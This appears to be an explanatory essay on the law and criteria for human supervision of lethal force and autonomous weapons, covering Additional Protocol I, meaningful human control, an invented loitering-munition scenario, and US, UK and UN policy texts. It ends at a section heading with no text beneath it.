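# Criteria for Supervising Lethal Force in Armed Conflict, and How to Adapt Them to the Conflict and to Soldiers Under Stress

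## Who supervises lethal force and what the law requires

Supervising lethal force means approving, limiting, watching and, if necessary, stopping the use of weapons in war. A supervisor may be a platoon commander who tells a machine-gun team when to open fire, a staff officer who approves an air strike, or an operator who watches a drone's video feed and can call off its attack. Their standards come partly from the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, which is the set of treaties and customary rules that govern conduct in war. The rest come from the orders each armed force gives its members. Both sets of standards were developed for human fighters and weapons aimed by people. They are hard to apply to weapons that find their own targets, and armed forces now have to work out who oversees these weapons and how.

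"Supervision" can mean both a commander's oversight of soldiers and a person's oversight of a weapon. A commander gives orders, which soldiers have to interpret. Soldiers ordered to hold a bridge decide for themselves whom to shoot at. They can notice that a man on the bank is carrying a fishing rod and not a gun, they can refuse an unlawful order, and they can stand trial. States are legally required to oversee soldiers under article 80 of Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. It says they must give orders that ensure respect for the law and "supervise their execution". Oversight of a rifle or a howitzer involves less. The gunner picks the target and then has only to aim well, keep the weapon in order and know where the rounds will land.

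An autonomous weapon brings these two relations together. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) defines it as a weapon that, once switched on, can find, choose and attack targets without further human action. In 2026 a UN expert group settled on similar wording for lethal weapons, which scholars dispute. The weapon carries a target profile, a set of indicators such as a shape or a heat pattern that its sensors and software can recognise, and it strikes when something in its surroundings matches. Whoever switched it on may therefore not know which object it will hit, where or when.

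A gunner is rarely in that position, but a commander who has sent out a patrol always is. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that the usual broad definition could include human combatants, since they too select and engage targets once someone has sent them out. They rightly count this as a flaw in the definition, but the likeness also explains why the natural questions about an autonomous weapon (what were its instructions, who was watching, who could have called it back) are questions about command. The likeness is limited, because a patrol leader who sees children beside the target can hold fire unprompted and may have to answer in court for failing to, whereas a weapon has no legal duties and cannot stand trial. For an attack with such a weapon to involve a judgement like the patrol leader's, a person has to supply it, either before launch or while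 the weapon is in the air.

### The rules for an attack

Additional Protocol I contains the main rules a supervisor applies. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence", so firing at the adversary is an attack even when the gun is there only to protect a convoy.

The first rule is distinction. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under article 52, an object is a military objective if, by its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank company may fire on lorries bringing fuel to enemy armour, but not on a lorry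 supplying the village petrol station. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Yordanova, in *Artificial Intelligence and Armed Conflicts*, warns that distinction is hard to apply because fighting has moved into cities and private contractors now do jobs that soldiers used to do. Article 51 also bans indiscriminate attacks, including any attack with a weapon that its user cannot direct at a specific military objective, which makes the ban directly relevant to weapons that search for their own targets.

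An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. The rule of proportionality, in article 51(5)(b), forbids an attack that may be expected to cause incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". For example, a battery commander who locates one enemy mortar in a crowded market holds fire, because silencing it does not justify killing dozens of shoppers. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so the rule concerns what the commander could expect at the time of the decision, regardless of what happened afterwards. The treaty contains no formula for weighing lives against military gain, and two conscientious commanders may disagree about the same strike.

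Article 57, on precautions in attack, sets out the duties that follow from these prohibitions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must pick the one whose attack endangers civilians least. They must also warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit it. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the civilian harm would be excessive, the attack must stop. For example, a pilot who sees a bus turn onto the bridge must break off the bombing run.

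Article 57 assigns the duty to verify to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but it does not specify who must cancel or suspend one. The most natural reading is that this second duty falls on anyone able to stop the attack, including both a drone operator with an abort command and the officer who gave the order. The duty begins only when a fact "becomes apparent", and it is hard to see how that could happen if nobody is watching the attack. A state that wants to use weapons out of contact with their operators has to explain either how the weapons will detect a relevant change or why none is likely in the time and place chosen.

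Under article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt is presumed to be a civilian. A sentry who cannot tell whether a figure on a ridge is holding a rifle or a shepherd's crook must therefore treat him as a civilian. Article 52(3) contains a matching presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough, which creates a difficulty for software because a programmer has to enter a figure.

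The last of the basic rules protects people who are hors de combat, a French phrase for "out of the fight". Under article 41, a person is hors de combat if he is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of wounds or sickness, provided he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. A tank driver who climbs out of the hatch with raised hands is no longer a lawful target, but becomes one again if he reaches for a rifle. The rule also protects anyone who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as hors de combat, so an attacker cannot avoid it by choosing not to look. Article 40 prohibits any order that there be no survivors.

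### Which states the rules bind

According to the Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the treaty by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed it. Several of these six states have large armed forces and have recently fought wars.

Much of the Protocol's content still binds them through customary international law, which consists of rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute, West Point's center for the study of the law of war, explains that a customary rule binds every state except one that persistently objected while the rule was forming, and that no state can use its domestic law to excuse a breach. The disagreements are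 about which of the Protocol's rules have become custom, and in what form.

The presumption of civilian status shows how such a disagreement can narrow. The US Department of Defense (DoD) formerly objected to it in its Law of War Manual, on the grounds that a legal presumption might encourage defenders to stop separating their forces from civilians, and that fighters without uniforms might exploit it, putting civilians in more danger. The Department reversed its position in July 2023. The new text, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, requires decision-makers to presume that persons and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, then the Department's General Counsel, described this as a legal duty in the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*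 (2023). She added that the law does not prevent commanders from deciding quickly, in good faith, on the information they have. The US rule may still differ from the Protocol, which requires that a person be considered a civilian in case of doubt. The US text makes protection the starting presumption, and much then depends on how strong the contrary information has to be to overcome it.

The same revision added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets, and a strike in 2026 illustrates how verification can fail. In the first hours of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit a school in the city of Minab and killed almost 170 people, most of them children. *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course*, an article republished by the website RecentlyHeard, cites defence officials who said that Iran's military had once occupied the building. They also said that the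 US government had intelligence that the building had since become a school, but that this information never reached the strike's planners. The officials are unnamed, and their account may be incomplete. If it is right, the failure was in sharing intelligence, long before the launch. Whether such a mistake is also a crime depends on separate legal tests.

### The commander's duty to prevent and punish

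Commanders are responsible for their subordinates' conduct as well as their own attacks. Article 87 of the Protocol obliges states to require commanders to prevent breaches of the law by the people under their command and, where necessary, to suppress them and report them to the competent authorities. Commanders must make sure that their subordinates know their obligations. A commander who learns that subordinates are about to commit a breach must take the steps needed to stop it, and one who learns of a past breach must start disciplinary or criminal proceedings where appropriate.

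Article 86 makes superiors personally liable for failing to act. The fact that a subordinate committed a breach does not absolve a superior who knew of it, or had information that should have led to that conclusion, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it. For example, a company commander who reads two reports of a platoon shooting prisoners and sends the same platoon out again without a word would be liable if it shot prisoners a third time. Lawyers call this command responsibility. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), it is customary law in both wars between states and civil wars, so it does not depend on ratification. Article 82 obliges states to have legal advisers available to commanders.

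These rules do not fit machines well, because Articles 86 and 87 concern subordinates and "other persons" under a commander's control, and a munition is neither. Commanders can still be responsible for the people who use the weapon, for instance if they know that operators are launching munitions outside their orders and let them continue. The person who launches an autonomous weapon, however, is directly responsible for it, as someone who decided upon an attack. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) includes the argument that this person is a better candidate for blame than the weapon, and the reply that it seems unfair to blame whoever switched on a machine for its unpredictable act.

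Boulanin and colleagues answer that reply with conditions on use. In their view, an autonomous weapon can be used lawfully only if people can reliably foresee whether its effects would break the law, administer its operation and limit its effects as the law requires, and trace what it did back to the people responsible. If so, nobody may lawfully use a weapon that is too unpredictable for anyone to answer for. This argument is persuasive, but it leaves open how much foresight is enough.

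Boulanin and colleagues conclude that existing law also gives no general answer on whether a person has to make the judgement at all. They found two readings among governments and experts. Some hold that the law regulates effects, so an armed force may use any mixture of people and machines as long as the results are lawful. Others hold that the law also requires human evaluation because, for example, only a person can assess proportionality in the required sense. It is also unclear whether one person or several are responsible for using such a weapon. The US Department of Defense policy on these weapons, reissued in January 2023, places the duty to act with appropriate care on those who authorise the use of the weapon, those who direct it and those who operate it.

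### Rules of engagement

The same US policy lists "applicable rules of engagement" separately from the law of war. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how its members may use force. A government writes them for a particular operation, often in secret, and can change them at short notice. They are often stricter than the law because they also serve political and military aims, such as keeping an ally's support or avoiding a clash with a neutral state's aircraft. For example, the law may permit a platoon to destroy an armoured car at the edge of a village, while the platoon's rules of engagement require a call to battalion headquarters first. A soldier who skips the call has disobeyed an order and may face discipline, but has not committed a war crime.

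A government can also loosen these orders. Early in the war with Iran, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised "no stupid rules of engagement", as RecentlyHeard's article reports. He could lift restrictions that the United States had imposed on itself, but not those imposed by law. No rule of engagement can permit fire on a surrendering crew, for example. Supervisors therefore need to know which of their restrictions come from law and which from orders, because a superior officer can waive only the orders.

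### Remote control, decision support and autonomy

How much a machine contributes to an attack varies, and three types of system recur in the debate.

A person operating a remotely controlled weapon finds the target, steers the weapon and fires from a distance. The MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone that a crew flies over a satellite link, works this way. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that US policy classes such drones as semi-autonomous weapons. The supervisor watches the camera feed and decides on each shot. The weak point is the communication link between the operator and the weapon. A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the US policy argued in War on the Rocks that the war between Russia and Ukraine had shown the need for weapons with more artificial intelligence (AI), because electronic jamming can cut off remotely piloted ones.

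A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets and leaves the decision to attack to a person. The American Maven Smart System, for example, combines imagery and other sensor data and marks possible targets on a screen. Each proposed target is called a nomination. Because the software doesn't fire weapons, policies on autonomous weapons can fail to cover it, even though it shapes what the supervisor looks at. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, said that the Department had used many such systems to plan strikes in the war with Iran, and that a proposal in Congress would bring them under some form of governance.

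An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Such weapons predate the current debate. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots at incoming missiles, works this way once a crew has activated it. Sailors can watch it and switch it off, but according to the entry *Warfare*, their ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine". Lundgren and Wood also count landmines and missiles that home in on radar transmitters as autonomous weapons. The rules on attack are easier to follow with the Phalanx than with a weapon that searches a road, because an object flying at a warship at missile speed is seldom civilian.

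The boundaries between these types can move without any change in hardware. A Bloomberg News report on revised US targeting doctrine, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a planned shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that the Department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The two statements are compatible because the doctrine concerns future systems and the official was describing current ones.

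### An invented example: the road near the town

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. An infantry company is defending farmland beside a town. Its commander, a captain, expects enemy armoured vehicles to come down the only paved road after dark. The company has loitering munitions, small drones that circle an area until they find a target, then dive on it and explode. A sergeant operates them. Each drone has a camera, software with a target profile for armoured vehicles, and a radio link that the enemy can sometimes jam.

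Civilians also use the road. Farmers drive tractors and tracked excavators along it, buses run between the town and the next village, and families sometimes leave at night with their belongings on a trailer. Houses stand close to the road where it enters the town.

The sergeant can use the same munition in three ways. If the link is working, the sergeant can steer it by video and pick the target. The software can propose vehicles as targets and wait for the sergeant to decide. Or the munition can search the road and strike by itself, with or without anyone watching. In all three cases, an enemy troop carrier is a military objective and a bus is not. But the situation can change during the flight if, for example, the carrier stops beside an occupied house or its crew climbs out with raised hands.

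The captain authorises each mission and is responsible for supervising the sergeant. Under the company's rules of engagement, any strike inside the town requires permission from battalion headquarters, where a legal adviser is on call.

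## Six criteria a human supervisor should meet

The captain can have authority over the sergeant without either of them controlling the munition. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes a person who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. If each press fires a weapon, a human has fired it without knowing what it will hit or why the bulb lit up. This person lacks what is usually called "meaningful human control." Article 36, a campaign group in London, introduced the phrase in 2013, and it became a major theme of UN talks on autonomous weapons the next year.

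Four accounts describe what such control consists of. Horowitz and Scharre looked at how armed forces already use weapons, from infantry raids to air combat beyond visual range, and found three components common to the acceptable cases: operators make informed, conscious decisions; they have enough information to ensure that what they do is lawful; and the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, give them effective control. Roff and Moyes's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016) starts from control over technology of any kind. It calls for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with a chance to intervene, and accountability.

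The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) concludes that what the user intends must be directly and closely connected to what the weapon does in a specific attack. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under "tracing", at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for it. Both conditions come from the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an act if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A person under a powerful drug fails the first requirement because they do not respond to reasons, while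 a brainwashed person fails the second because somebody else planted the reasons they respond to.

Six criteria follow from the four accounts and the rules on attack, though none of the accounts lists them in this form. A supervisor should know the target and its surroundings, understand how the weapon behaves and fails, judge that this attack is lawful and right, have the power to limit and stop it, have enough time and a fit state of mind, and be a named person to whom others can trace responsibility. The accounts agree most about information and responsibility, and least about the power to stop an attack.

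| Criterion | Horowitz and Scharre | Roff and Moyes | ICRC | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target and surroundings | Enough information to judge lawfulness | Accurate information on the context of use | Possibly continuous awareness during the attack | The system responds to morally relevant facts |
| Weapon | Testing and training | Predictable, reliable, transparent technology | Predictability and reliability | Someone understands its capabilities and effects |
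| Judgement | An informed, conscious decision | A human legal judgement on each attack | Intent tied to the specific attack | Human reasons guide the system, though not always the operator's |
| Limiting and stopping | Effective control, but no need for an abort | A potential for timely intervention | Limits, and a strong case for an off switch | Control need not be close in time or space |
| Time and state of mind | No fixed minimum | Action while the information is still relevant | Enough time to respond | Psychological capacity to respond |
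| Named person | An identifiable person decides | Identifiable people answer for action and inaction | Responsibility stays with humans | One person both understands the system and accepts responsibility |

### Knowing the target and its surroundings

A supervisor must know what is in the target area to verify a target, as article 57 requires, and to estimate the harm to people nearby. Experts disagree about how much knowledge is enough. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a non-governmental group, demanded in 2014 that a commander have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area". Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have used weapons without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult. They prefer Article 36's word, "adequate", which they take to mean enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to make an informed decision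 about whether the act is lawful. Under that standard, a pilot who bombs a planned target may rely on the officers and lawyers who checked it, and each of them answers for their own part.

Their standard is better because supervisors can meet it, but it requires more of them when the weapon is autonomous. The ICRC contrasts a gunner, who is instructed to attack a specific armoured vehicle at a specific place and time, with the user of an autonomous weapon, who attacks whatever matches the weapon's target profile within an area and a period. The supervisor therefore needs to know what else in the area might match that profile during that period, as well as where the enemy is.

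An inspector could ask a supervisor what they knew about everything in the area that the weapon might have struck, who told them, and how old the information was. If the unnamed officials' account of the Minab school strike is right, the planners would have failed on the age of their information.

### Understanding how the weapon behaves and fails

Nobody can direct a weapon at a military objective without knowing roughly what the weapon will do, so the ban on indiscriminate attacks already implies some understanding of it. A good test score does not provide that understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies by looking for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Borrowing from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, they ask what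 a system would report if the facts were different, such as whether it would report children at the target if there were any and none if there were not. A weapon that recognises tanks by some feature that tractors share could pass every trial on a firing range with no tractors.

Some software goes on learning after its tests, and the ICRC points out that the tests then no longer show how it will behave.

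Supervisors have to find these things out before an attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare them with airline pilots, who should check beforehand whether a plane's automatic systems will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. The designers have a duty to make that check possible. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom they cite, says a general should consider the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, and how much supervision the mission needs. The general should also consider whether the staff could switch the weapon off immediately, whether the enemy could take it over, and how much training its operators have had. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders will manage all this just because a procedure tells them to.

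An inspector can ask the supervisor what the weapon mistakes for its target and how the supervisor knows. A supervisor who can only repeat the manufacturer's accuracy figure does not understand the weapon well enough to use it near civilians.

### Judging that the attack is lawful and right

Emily Defina, a legal adviser with the ICRC, argues in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that rules such as proportionality call for value judgements about a particular situation, which only people can make. She adds that decisions people made when designing or buying the weapon cannot replace the user's control during an attack. Roff and Moyes reach a similar conclusion from article 57. Because it addresses the people who plan or decide on an attack, they infer that a person must make a legal judgement about each attack, at the level where the fighting takes place, and that a general's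 order for the whole campaign would not be enough.

Those who read the law as regulating only effects would reject this inference.

The moral argument does not depend on the wording of a treaty. The ICRC observes that if a weapon kills a vehicle's crew because the vehicle matched a target profile, the match explains what caused their deaths but may not justify them. A person who sees the same vehicle can also decide not to attack, even if it is a lawful target. For example, a lieutenant might let a damaged troop carrier retreat after the battle is over.

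The criterion has to cover what the supervisor decided as well as whether they decided, because a supervisor can make a bad judgement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the case of a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon does what the commander wants, so it is under meaningful human control, and the commander is guilty.

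Here the inspector might ask why the supervisor attacked this target at this moment, given the harm they expected. "The system flagged it" is a failing answer because it suggests automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, or what the ICRC calls a "moral buffer", where operators treat the machine as an authority and shift responsibility on to it.

### Being able to limit the attack and stop it

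The duty to break off an attack when the facts change means little if nobody can do it. The ICRC sees a strong argument for constant supervision and a working off switch, since circumstances can change at any point after activation. Horowitz and Scharre deny that control requires a way to abort. They point out that nobody can call back a thrown stone, and that commanders have been able to redirect or cancel a projectile in flight only with modern weapons.

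They are right about stones and shells, which land before much can change. Their argument is weaker for a weapon that searches for its target. The ICRC contrasts a ten-minute flight with two days of loitering, and recalls that anti-personnel mines did so much indiscriminate harm partly because they stayed active indefinitely. Limits on where and how long a weapon can search can partly replace an off switch, and vice versa. A supervisor can do without an abort command if the munition can search only one empty field for five minutes, but needs one if it patrols a valley all night. Roff and Moyes would also accept intervention by another system or an automatic process, though the ICRC warns that self-destruct devices are not always reliable, as experience with landmines showed.

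To test this, an inspector could ask who could have stopped the attack if a bus had turned onto the road, how they would have done it, and how late they could have done it. The crew of a gun as fast as the Phalanx may be able to prevent only the second mistake. Whether that is acceptable depends on how likely the first mistake is and who would be hit.

### Having enough time and a fit state of mind

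The International Committee for Robot Arms Control also asked for "sufficient time for deliberation" on the target and the likely effects of the attack. Taken literally, this would rule out much ordinary combat. Horowitz and Scharre note that soldiers who enter a room may have a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a fighter. But much of the thinking can take place earlier, in training and planning, so the supervisor needs enough time for the judgements that remain. An operator who only has to check that a tank crew has not surrendered may need a few seconds, but weighing the danger to a family in the house behind the tank takes longer.

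A supervisor needs to be able to think clearly, as well as have time to do so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a person can be present and able to affect what happens but still lack control, because they do not have the psychological capacity to respond properly in the circumstances. Fear, fatigue and shock can all reduce that capacity.

A supervisor should be rested and have enough time and attention for each decision. An operator who has approved thirty target nominations in ten minutes at the end of a double shift is not much different from someone who presses a fire button whenever a light bulb comes on.

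### Responsibility traceable to a named person

Criminal courts usually require that the accused knew what they were doing and had the capacity and opportunity to do otherwise. Armed forces cannot meet this requirement just by writing a person's name on a form. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain tracing with the example of a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. Similarly, a commander who launches a weapon without finding out how it works can be responsible for a mistake that no one could have prevented once the weapon was in the air.

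They also show how responsibility can disappear even when everyone behaves conscientiously. The programmers know what the weapon cannot do, but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions about its use. The commanders accept that responsibility, but overestimate the weapon because they have trained too little with it. As a result, nobody both understands the weapon's limits and feels responsible for its use. Horowitz and Scharre's real example of such an accountability gap is the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft early in the Iraq war in 2003 and killed the pilots.

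An inspector should ask who decided to use the weapon and whether that person knew its limits. If they did not, the military has identified someone to blame but has not shown that anyone was in control of the weapon.

### The criteria on the road near the town

Suppose the captain wants a munition to search the road on its own for half an hour after dark. An hour ago, a scout reported an enemy column four kilometres away and a tracked excavator digging a ditch beside the road. The captain knows roughly where the enemy is, but not where the excavator is now. Nathan Wood, a researcher on the ethics of war, notes in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that anti-tank weapons can mistake construction and farm machinery for armoured vehicles. So the sergeant has to find out whether an excavator would fool this munition's camera at night. If nobody has tested this, the captain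 should assume it would.

The captain can judge in advance that destroying a troop carrier on the open stretch of road justifies some risk to a field barn, and that a strike beside the houses does not justify the risk to the people in them. No advance judgement covers a crew that climbs out with raised hands, so somebody needs to watch and be ready to call off a dive. The captain also sets limits that still apply if the radio link is jammed: one strike, within half an hour, on the open stretch only.

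The sergeant has been awake since the previous morning and is steering a second drone. Someone else has to take over the second drone, and the captain should also replace the sergeant if a rested operator is available. The log records that the captain authorised the mission, the limits, and what the captain and the sergeant both knew about the excavator.

On these facts, the munition should not search alone. The software can suggest vehicles, and the operator can decide on each one by video. If jamming cuts the link, the munition has to abandon its search, because the excavator may still be there. The captain could reconsider if the scout reported that the excavator had gone and that no other civilian vehicle could reach that stretch.

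### Vagueness and double standards

Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, supports a requirement of meaningful human control but says that without further refinement the standard is "useless, and potentially harmful". Horowitz and Scharre likewise feared that the phrase would only shift the argument to what "meaningful" means. Dividing control into six criteria removes part of the vagueness, since an inspector can check a log, a test report or a duty roster. The thresholds remain unsettled, however, because nobody can say in general how recent a scout's report must be or how many errors a target profile may produce. Tracking is similarly vague about whose reasons the system should respond to and how reliably. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, set out to resolve an ambiguity in the framework.

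But "feasible" and "excessive" are vague too, and armed forces have to apply them in every attack. Some of the variation is deliberate, as in UN drafts that call for "context-appropriate" human judgement and control. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the debate move from defining autonomous weapons to specifying what control over them consists of, which seems the right response to vagueness.

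Wood objects instead that critics hold autonomous weapons to a standard the law sets for no weapon. The principle of distinction, he argues, binds attackers. A rifle or a bomb cannot tell soldiers from civilians, so the people using it must. He therefore rejects the critics' argument that autonomous weapons violate the principle because they cannot reliably tell the two apart.

Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians usually work inside, and a few dozen more work in an office building next door during the day. Wood stipulates that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate and that the attacker has two weapons. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the command centre and pose a small risk to the offices. A small autonomous drone with a gun would kill the soldiers and three to five civilians, because its software sometimes misidentifies a mop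 as a rifle or a telephone receiver as a pistol. Wood concludes that the attacker may use the drone, and must prefer it to the bomb, because the law requires attackers to minimise civilian harm. One might object that the drone picks civilians out as targets, whereas the bomb kills them incidentally. Wood answers that the drone is not an agent and so cannot breach the law, and that the attacker directs either weapon at the command centre.

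The example shows that a weapon's mistakes do not make every use of it unlawful. The ICRC could object that "it mistook his mop for a rifle" explains the cleaner's death but does not justify it. That objection is weaker here because the bomb would have killed him without anyone considering him individually either.

However, most of the six criteria still hold despite Wood's argument, because they apply to the supervisor. Wood himself wants users to ask what a weapon does reliably, what it does badly, and when it is likely to strike civilians. The attacker in his example knows the answers, and knows who is in the building. The example also excludes a third choice, which is to have a person approve each of the drone's shots by video. If that person could tell a mop from a rifle, the duty to minimise harm would favour this choice wherever it was feasible.

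The disagreement is sharper over what happens after launch. Wood treats everything after deployment as the execution of a process, like the flight of a shell. That fits a short attack on one building, but not a long search along a road that civilians use. Roff and Moyes had already argued in 2016 that requiring compliance with the law is not enough, because the law does not fix how long an "attack" may last or how far apart its targets may be. A user could call a weapon's week-long search across a province one attack and formally satisfy the rule with a single judgement at launch, despite being able to foresee very little. Roff and Moyes would forbid a weapon from moving from one attack to the next without a human order. Wood accepts that a weapon without limits on time and area could put large areas at grave risk, but he expects the existing rules to deal with it case by case. While the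 extent of an attack remains unsettled, requiring explicit limits on time and area is safer.

Wood's comparison with soldiers is harder to answer. An infantryman who clears a trench may hear a wounded enemy scream, and must hold fire if the man can no longer defend himself. A pilot who strafes the same trench cannot tell whether the man is defenceless, and the law does not expect him to. It judges both on the information reasonably available to them at the time, which lawyers call the Rendulic rule, after a German general tried following the Second World War. Wood would judge the use of a drone with poor sensors in the same way. This is fair where nothing better is available, but it does not excuse a commander who leaves a drone with a better camera in the truck, because the duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapon.

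The criteria are more demanding for a person who supervises a machine than for one who commands soldiers, because a patrol out of radio range still has a leader who can call off the attack. According to Wood, machines can reliably recognise gestures such as raised hands, and some weapons already do. A supervisor with such a weapon has less to watch for, but still has to decide beforehand how far to trust it and answer for that decision.

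## How governments have written the criteria

The captain on the road near the town can decide how to use the munition, but the captain's government sets the standards for supervising it, through the treaties it has joined and the policies it has written. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for more than a decade in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that bans or restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. In September 2026 an expert group of these states adopted a set of "elements" for a future agreement. The text is non-binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, so it doesn't change the captain's legal duties. But it is the closest thing governments have to a common list of criteria.

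### American and British policy

The US policy of January 2023, Directive 3000.09, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve each attack. Under its more concrete rules, developers must test the weapon realistically, and trained operators must be able to understand its interface and switch its functions on and off. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or seek further input from the operator.

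An American captain could therefore let an approved munition search the road on its own for half an hour. The directive would require the time limit but would not by itself require anyone to watch the video.

The British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, a 2024 directive on dependable AI, covers military AI in general, including decision-support software. It puts into practice the ministry's five 2022 principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. These correspond well to the criteria on understanding the weapon and naming a responsible person, but they are too general for a captain to use in deciding how long a munition may search.

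### The UN draft of December 2025 and the ICRC's additions

In Geneva, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked from a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is close to a checklist for supervisors. Its central sentence makes "context-appropriate human judgement and control" necessary to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law.

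Under the draft, states should operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations. They should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should have a mechanism that destroys or disables it. The draft also covers realistic testing, training, understandable interfaces and the investigation of incidents.

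The ICRC supported a later version of this draft, from July 2026, as a basis for negotiations. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions, one of which would ban autonomous weapons that a person's presence triggers or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire them.

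The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. Objects that qualify as targets only through their use, purpose or location can lose that status before the weapon arrives. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. Under these proposals the captain's munition could still target enemy troop carriers, but not soldiers on foot or the buses and farm trailers that the enemy might borrow.

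The table compares these texts with the six criteria from the previous section. Its last column records how the UN text changed in 2026.

| Criterion | US directive, 2023 | ICRC, August 2026 | GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | Changes to the UN text in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target and surroundings | Appropriate care under the law of war | Only objects that are military by nature; no weapons aimed at people | A defined perimeter and military objects only | The July draft lacked the limit to military objects |
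| Weapon | Realistic tests, training, a readable interface | Adequate predictability and reliability | Realistic tests and training; effects that users can anticipate | Predictability and reliability added by July, cut in September |
| Judgement | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Human judgement and control, with specific measures | A human assesses legal obligations, with regard for ethics | "Control and human judgement"; ethics cut |
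| Limiting and stopping | Attacks within a set time and area, or the weapon stops or seeks input | The UN draft's measures as a minimum | Limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks; timely deactivation | Number of attacks missing from the draft of 1 September |
| Time and state of mind | Operator training | No addition to the UN draft | Training; measures against automation bias | No reported addition on fatigue or stress |
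| Named person | Duties on those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon | No addition to the UN draft | Individual accountability within a chain of command | Measures on accountability kept |

The row on time and state of mind is the weakest. The December draft contains measures against automation bias but nothing on fatigue, fear or workload. A state could follow every measure in it and still put a sergeant who has been awake since the previous morning in charge of the munition. Neither the chair's summary of the final report nor Human Rights Watch's account of it mentions a provision on these conditions. Singapore's delegate came closest to the subject in the debate of 1 September, when he pointed out that nobody has the cognitive capacity to intervene meaningfully when air defences have only seconds to react, but he was arguing against a demand for continuous human control.

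### "Meaningful", "appropriate" and "context-appropriate"

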